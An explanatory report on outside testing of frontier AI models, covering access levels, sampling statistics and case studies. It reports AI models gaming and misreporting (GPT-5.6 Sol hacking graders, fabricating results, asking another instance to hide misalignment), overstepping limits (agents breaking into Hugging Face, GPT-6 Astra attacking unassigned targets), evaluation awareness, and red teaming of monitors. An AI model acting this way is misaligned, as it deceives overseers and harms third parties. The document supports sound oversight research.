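# Third-party and peer evaluation of frontier AI models: who tests, what they find, and how pay sorts the testers

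## In-house, third-party and peer testing: who does what

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to misbehave, or whether the protections around it hold. Most safety evaluations test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that build these models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, are called labs. They test their own models in-house, and since 2023 some have also let outsiders test them. Third-party evaluation is testing or review by a body that neither builds the model nor competes with its builder, while peer evaluation is one lab testing another lab's model. An outside evaluator is any tester who does not work for the lab that built the model.

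No law required outside testing in September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so the labs choose whom to let in and on what terms. The main disagreements are about whether outsiders find risks that the labs miss, what keeps them from finding more, and who ends up doing the testing when labs and evaluators recruit from the same small pool of people.

### What the tests look for

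Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), describes the methods. The cheapest is a set of questions, with a language model grading the answers against a rubric written by domain experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a longer job, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find something hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

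UK AISI warned against making strong claims from the automated tests alone. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives one reason for caution: a quiz about pathogens may measure only general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a biological weapon.

Behaviour tests measure what a model is inclined to do. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly working against the developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend). These tests have their own problem, called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate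 them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

Safeguard tests examine the refusals, filters and monitoring systems meant to keep a capable model from causing harm. In October 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an evaluation nonprofit, published the results of one such test. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

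The balance between these tests has shifted. In January 2025 Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how labs had until then relied on the argument that a model that cannot do dangerous things must be safe to release. That argument was already weakening. On one benchmark, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the trade outlet Forkast reported was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack in the company's safety policy. A lab cannot defend releasing such a model by arguing that it lacks dangerous capabilities, at least for cyberattack. It has to rely on safeguards and the model's behaviour, which are both harder to test.

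### A lab's own test cycle

In-house testing starts from a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. The early safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. Testers who want to get past a model's refusals use a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones.

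Next comes elicitation, the effort that goes into getting the model to show what it can do. UK AISI's list of techniques includes:

- rewording the prompts and adjusting the model's settings
- fine-tuning, which is extra training for the task at hand
- breaking the safeguards
- scaffolding, software around the model that gives it tools and lets it work in repeated steps

The value of a test result depends on how hard the testers try. TIME, which visited METR's researchers in 2024, reported their reasoning that if a model is given every advantage and still gets nowhere near completing a dangerous task, neither it nor a slightly stronger model is likely to manage the task after release. A model's failure in a half-hearted test doesn't support that conclusion. Testers can also make a model look more capable than it is by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI uses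 separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

The lab then compares the result with a danger threshold from its safety policy, such as the point at which a model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Sometimes this requires a separate experiment. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with openly available weights, OpenAI trained it adversarially to find out whether a malicious user could raise it to the "High" level in biology or cyberattack. UK AISI's stated goal is for evaluators to decide in advance which test results count as crossing a threshold.

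The Frontier Model Forum describes a second stage for models that cross the threshold, in which the lab adds protections, tests whether they work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the company decides whether to release the model or postpone it. The company often publishes a system card alongside the model. This report includes the safety results, but NPR noted that it can give little detail about how the lab reached them.

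In in-house testing, the same company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and earns money from the release. This can go wrong even if everyone is honest. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI itself gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for inviting outsiders.

### The kinds of outside evaluator

Most of the small specialist groups are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and they tend to stick to one field. METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously, Apollo Research on deception and SecureBio on biology, while Transluce is examining how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. These groups don't profit from a model's sales, but they depend on the labs. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a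 reason to stay on good terms with the labs. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Commercial firms do similar work for a fee. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI. Accenture, a consultancy, evaluates Anthropic from the inside through its AI business, Faculty, and Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. Several other evaluators have said in an open letter that this kind of tie should disqualify a firm from the role.

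Government institutes, mainly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), do not sell AI products or depend on testing fees. They can also draw on national security knowledge that private testers lack. UK AISI wrote that the science was too new for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

Rival labs Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic argued in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* that there are too many possible test scenarios for any one team to explore. Few outsiders can match a competitor's experience with frontier models, but a competitor also has an interest in what it finds.

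Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the other two conditions as sufficient access and freedom to publish. Time belongs on the list as well. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. No kind of tester has everything:

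| Tester | Knowledge of the model | Access | Time | Freedom to publish | Commercial stake | Specialist skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own team | Fullest | Widest | From training to release and after | Company decides | Sells the model | Strong on models, thinner in classified or niche fields |
| Nonprofit | What the lab shares | By agreement, from a rate-limited interface to near-employee | Often two weeks or less before release | Varies; many need the lab's approval | No sales, but needs continued access | Deep in one field |
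| Commercial firm | What the lab shares | By contract | By contract | By contract | Lab is a client | Security, technical assurance |
| Government institute | What the lab shares | By voluntary agreement | Days to several weeks, by depth of test | Limited by commercial and state secrecy | None | National security threats |
| Rival lab | Knows the craft, not this model's training | By mutual agreement | By mutual agreement | Both labs published in 2025 | Competes with the builder | Testing frontier models |

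### Testing, reviewing, auditing, investigating

People use "evaluation" loosely for several jobs that require different materials. In the strict sense, an evaluator runs tests on a model, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026, which requires access to the model and enough time to test it.

A reviewer examines the lab's evidence and reasoning instead of testing the model. METR, for example, has reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose a stated level of risk. Few organisations outside the big labs have the infrastructure for adversarial training on the scale of the gpt-oss experiment, so OpenAI gave outside assessors its methods and results and asked for recommendations rather than a fresh test. It adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing a method on paper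 cannot catch mistakes that only show up when somebody runs the test.

An audit checks a lab's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Little of the work so far fits that description. OpenAI announced assessments by four outside groups in November 2026. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something closer to an audit, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the lab for a period, with access to its internal systems and some or all of its staff.

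Incident investigators study failures that have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and METR and Redwood Research later documented the incident. METR proposes investigating such cases by reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, very little of which is possible with access to the model alone.

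### From ARC Evals to the embedded evaluators

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years as a researcher there. She told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should be developing AI evaluations, and that she expected to be more effective outside the company because she was one of its most openly critical employees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation led by Paul Christiano, hired her and incubated the project as ARC Evals, according to METR's announcement as excerpted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. In March 2023 ARC published an account of its evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which were among the first outside tests of frontier models. In its early work, the team tested whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, acquiring computing power and making more copies. ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit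 in December 2023 and took the name METR, and it is now the best-known outside tester. By the time it became independent, it had also introduced the idea of the frontier safety policy, which labs now use as a standard for their testing.

Governments followed quickly. The British institute began building its team in November 2023, signed a memorandum with its American counterpart and was soon testing labs' models before release. In February 2025 the American institute took on a commercial partner, as Scale AI reported in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Some outside testing came after deployment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, METR and Apollo Research did their work after the company had deployed the text version of the model. For o3, in 2025, both government institutes and several private groups received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates,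 according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). CNBC still described the evaluators as a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until the late summer of 2026. Then, after the Hugging Face break-in and a run of similar incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work within their companies. By mid-October six METR employees had office space and company computers at Anthropic.

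## What outside evaluators may see, and what that lets them find

Outside evaluators can only report on what a lab lets them examine. If they never see a model with its safeguards off, they can learn little from even a long run of refusals about what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers also decide what form the access takes. A lab therefore controls how strong the outside evidence about its own models can be.

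*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. Having more of one rarely makes up for lacking another. For example, testers who had all the training data but could not see the model's internals would still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour.

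### The access ladder

The most limited form of access is the public interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators had nothing more at the end of 2025. They can test whether the released product misbehaves and whether its safeguards resist attack, but they can't tell how capable the underlying model is, because refusals hide its abilities and rate limits keep samples small. By the time they find a danger, the public is already using the model. Researchers who test a model without the lab's agreement also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

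At the next level of access, the lab provides the model before release with its safeguards off. Testers may get several checkpoints, a helpful-only version and a switch for the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. They can then test the claim that a model couldn't help with an attack even if someone removed its protections. They can also estimate how much the filters contribute by comparing results with the filters on and off. This is still black-box access, in which testers only send inputs and read outputs. No set of prompts covers everything a user might type, so the results depend heavily on the testers' ingenuity. Black-box methods also have a poor record of finding backdoors.

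Some labs also show testers the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. This helps testers distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). It can also show that a deception was deliberate. However, testers still can't see any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

Fine-tuning is a form of grey-box access, which gives testers a partial view of the model's workings. They can train the model on their own data to draw out abilities that prompting misses, which is especially useful when customers will be able to fine-tune it themselves. Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Testers still can't freely search and change the model's internals.

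With white-box access, testers can read and alter activations, the internal signals a model produces as it works, and use gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output. They can then look for internal signs of lying, suppress them and see how the model's behaviour changes. On openly available models, testers have used these methods to find harmful behaviour that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed model.

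Access to training data and internal documents lets evaluators test a different set of claims. Full reports of a lab's own tests can reveal cherry-picked results, and the thresholds of its filters show whether its safeguards work as described. Outside evaluators have usually received less than this. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues found no lab that appeared to have given evaluators more than basic information about its training data.

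Even good documents can't show whether staff follow them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have had no access to a lab's live internal systems, which makes the safeguards on internal use hard to judge. Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap, but thezvi judged that OpenAI's first agreements fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

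### Two ways of grading access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for independent evaluators but doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to three standards named in the Code:

- **AL1, "best practice":** black-box access to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, with the chain of thought and switchable filters. Evaluators also get the system prompt, an outline of the training topics, statements about internal tests and details of the safeguards. They have at least 20 business days.
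- **AL2, "the state of the art":** all of AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model samples its answers, and a detailed description of the lab's own test methods.
- **AL3, "more innovative":** all of AL2, plus activations, gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports. Evaluators have more than 20 business days.

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large capability jumps and AL3 for cases where the release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the labs today. But their evidence that AL2 is the state of the art comes from separate examples, such as fine-tuning in one arrangement and log-probabilities in another, rather than from a single evaluation that included everything. They also acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

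Brundage and colleagues instead grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about the company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) require progressively less trust in what the company tells the auditor.

| Level | Length and main access | What it can catch | What it would miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, chain of thought, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
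| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, computing records, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, power to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
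| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

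The two schemes can diverge. An evaluator might have complete white-box access to a lab's flagship model while knowing nothing about a riskier internal model with wider permissions. That would meet the model-access part of AL3 but give little assurance about the company. Definitions of the access levels also vary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the AL1 to AL3 scale but moves the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. A lab that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold the chain of thought under this version but not under the original.

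### How much time and access evaluators have had

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared outside testing at eight companies, relying heavily on the companies' own survey answers. The longest continuous access that outside testers had before a release was between two and three weeks at OpenAI and between three and five weeks at Google DeepMind. xAI reported more than five weeks but didn't name its evaluators. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described its outside testing but didn't say how long it lasted. The comparison had no information on Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

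OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai reported giving evaluators, at most, a helpful-only or base model. Google DeepMind switched off its safety filters for evaluators but otherwise gave them only black-box access. Google DeepMind and xAI also gave evaluators higher query limits than ordinary customers. None of the four companies reported giving outsiders fine-tuning or white-box access.

The comparison gave no duration for Anthropic, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU Code's 20 business days are four working weeks, so OpenAI's longest test fell short and Google DeepMind's may have too. xAI's answer would exceed the standard, but it conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' finding that no lab appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's answer is also hard to check without the evaluators' names.

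Later evidence shows little sign of general improvement. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing. But Kasten's remark to NPR about short notice came two months later. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also cited short timeframes and limited information as reasons to question the strength of evaluators' findings.

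With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly run tests they already have. They usually lack the time to design new ones, build software around the model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. But a longer evaluation also gives the lab more time to change the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Time and query limits matter because some of the worst behaviours may be rare. If a model does something in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A behaviour with a rate of 0.5% would appear at least once in 200 runs about 63% of the time, so evaluators would miss it in more than a third of such tests.

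| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 200 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 29,956 |

The same formula shows how much testers can conclude from a clean result. If they see no cases in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small rates, *p* is close to 3/*n*. After 200 runs with no cases, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1.5%.

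If an agent test lasts an hour and the query limit allows ten runs at once, two weeks of testing around the clock produces 3,360 runs. If none of them produces an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 0.09%. At that rate, a million similar customer tasks a day could still produce almost 900 incidents.

Log-probabilities can reduce the number of runs testers need. If a dangerous answer depends on one or two words, testers can read the probability the model assigns to those words, even when it is one in ten thousand, instead of running the model until the answer appears. This method is harder to use on an agent that misbehaves over hundreds of steps, because there is no single probability to read.

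The formula also assumes that every run provides new information. If the 200 runs are 20 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the scenario completely determines whether the model misbehaves, the repeats add nothing and the upper bound rises from 1.5% to about 14%. Usually the repeats add some information, but less than new scenarios would. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs count as about 36 independent runs and the upper bound is about 8%.

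The bound also doesn't apply to situations unlike the ones in the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results generalize much beyond the specific settings in which researchers test a model. An attacker makes this worse by searching for the one unusual prompt that works, because random sampling might never include that prompt.

Evaluation awareness makes rare behaviours harder to catch. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 20 of 200 runs show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. The chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of such situations then falls from 63% to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the behaviour.

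### Apollo's case for white-box access

Experimental evidence indicates that this recognition changes behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about whether o3 was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning, so they would have seen only the better-behaved version.

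Reading the chain of thought reveals evaluation awareness only when the model mentions it. Anthropic trained detectors on the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote it down in only 0.8%. In another analysis, Anthropic translated internal states into text and found unspoken signs 16% of the time. When it suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common.

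Apollo Research argues from this that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. Safety training may stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing it, and activations are harder to disguise than words. It makes three demands:

- Evaluators should get, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations.
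- If a lab suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, outsiders should be able to do the same.
- Outsiders should have access equivalent to that of the lab's own testers unless the lab can show that they don't need it.

Anthropic's own staff produced the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 results, so the evidence supports looking inside models more than it supports letting outsiders do it. It doesn't show that an outside team with the same tools would have found more. A stronger reason for equal access is that an evaluator who can only send prompts can't repeat the experiments on a model's internals that a lab uses to defend a release. The detectors also need checking, because researchers use them to infer awareness from patterns in the activations rather than observe it directly.

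White-box access to a finished model would still leave some risks untested. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe dangers could arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before release. By the time evaluators examined the final checkpoint, the model could already have interfered with the training of its successor.

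### Theft, leaks and cost

Labs have reasons to limit what evaluators can access. The weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are among their most valuable assets, and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Even without the weights, outside researchers have used a commercial model's outputs to work out part of its internal structure, and log-probabilities make this easier. An evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only model or leak ways to get past a model's filters. Someone who works with several labs might unintentionally reveal one lab's methods to another.

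Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert studied these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support. They consulted 39 experts from labs, evaluation groups, government and the security industry. Their report names seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of how the lab built it
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
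- stolen login credentials
- access that stays open after the work ends

They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Querying the model and seeing evaluation results are among the least dangerous, but queries still carry some risk because a competitor can collect enough answers to train an imitation. One of their examples is Meta's LLaMA model, which the company gave to approved researchers in 2023. The complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

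That case supports restrictions on handing out weights, but it is a weaker reason to stop evaluators from studying activations on a lab's own servers, where the weights remain. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical, that their examples don't necessarily involve evaluators, and that their severity ratings are only indicative. So the security objection is strongest against giving evaluators copies of the weights and unrestricted power to alter a model, and much weaker against giving them more time or a longer chain of thought.

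A separate objection is the work for lab staff, who have to set up secure access, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and a dedicated contact person at the lab. They also note that companies in other industries routinely let outsiders inspect sensitive material under controls such as escorts, temporary accounts and on-site document rooms.

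Hurel and colleagues match protections to each risk. To prevent theft, a lab can keep the weights in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment, and block data exports. Login credentials can expire automatically, and evaluators can use hardware security keys and go through personnel screening. The lab is responsible for most of the technical work and shares responsibility with evaluators for many of the procedures and all of the contract terms. Hurel and colleagues also recommend common definitions of access, shared security standards and regular sharing of incident information, so that labs can base later restrictions on what has gone wrong.

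According to Charnock and colleagues, secure enclaves still require every party to be online at the same time, and other privacy-preserving tools are still too inefficient for computations on the scale of a frontier model. For now, white-box testing is more practical through a restricted connection to the lab's servers or on the lab's premises.

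## Outside tests of a model before its release

Outside testers usually work on a nearly finished model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, and its published account covers the test from the terms of access to the conclusions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the measurement that failed

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which, judging by its name, had no guardrails. METR could also read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI provided a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a questionnaire METR had used earlier in the year to ask about OpenAI's internal models. This covers much of the model access in AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels. METR's list of what it received doesn't include fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations.

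METR set out to measure Sol's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. METR records how often the model succeeds at each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the curve has the form

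P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours. It means that the model has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person ten hours.

Sol cheated too often for this to work. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it cautioned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect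 the rate.

METR then had to decide how to score the runs in which Sol cheated, and the answer depended almost entirely on that choice:

| Scoring of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
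| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Sol gets credit for answers it didn't work out |

The first figure would put Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than METR had measured for any other model.

The shape of the curve explains why a change in scoring can have such a large effect. Suppose that *k* is 1 and the longest tasks take a person 16 hours. A model that completes 41% of those tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. If rescoring its cheating raises that rate to 94%, the horizon becomes about 250 hours, even though no task is nearly that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. Only the 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, and its confidence interval extends well above it.

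METR's earlier measurements were much more precise. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the top of its range was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom under the standard method and almost 900 times the bottom if METR discards the cheating. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research and development (AI R&D) were getting harder to measure.

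METR didn't consider any of the three figures for Sol robust. It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI R&D possible and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR may well have been right, but it relied partly on evidence from the company it was checking, so its conclusion is only weak independent confirmation.

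### What OpenAI already knew about Sol

OpenAI had found similar misbehaviour itself. According to Transformer, many of the observations in OpenAI's system card came from "deployment simulation", in which researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new one respond. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results. OpenAI reported that this rate was higher than GPT-5.5's but low in absolute terms.

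METR and OpenAI broadly agreed on the model's behaviour. METR added the finding that cheating on hard tasks had become common enough to ruin a widely used measure of capability. OpenAI's figure of one in 400 comes from everyday work and does not reflect how common cheating is on hard tasks.

METR found the misbehaviour partly reassuring. Although METR had focused on capabilities rather than alignment, it reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report overt cheating, OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI with closely monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing incidents and not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

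This argument works best for a clumsy model. In one incident that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Apollo Research, which also tested Sol early, found that it mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or, as OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, it may have recognised them without writing that down. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said that a traditional pre-release test can't determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to a lab's internal systems.

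OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. That right mattered here because METR's own measurement had failed and its verdict relied partly on what OpenAI had told it in confidence. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

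### Claude Opus 5.5 in ten business days

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had API access to it for ten business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for AL1. Working under an unpaid agreement, METR tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

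METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate improvements over an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, rather than a sudden jump. On long tasks, it also saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

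Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, writing that the model was still far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and the company wrote that external testing was consistent with this.

The agreement is real but limited. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text, so readers can't tell whether the first draft differed. METR also said it had not set out to verify whether the model stayed below any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

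The five tasks mainly help answer METR's first question, about what the model can do. The second is about what had already happened inside the company, which no test of a model can show directly. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

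METR's test didn't cover alignment either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The same announcement calls Opus 5.5 the best performer to date on Anthropic's automated audit of model behaviour. METR's summary explicitly excludes this second claim, though a reader could easily assume METR had checked it.

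### GPT-6 Astra, better behaved or worse?

UK AISI's test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, produced a clearer disagreement with OpenAI. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises software that other people rely on. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). UK AISI ran the test entirely in simulation, whereas models reached real systems in some other tests that year.

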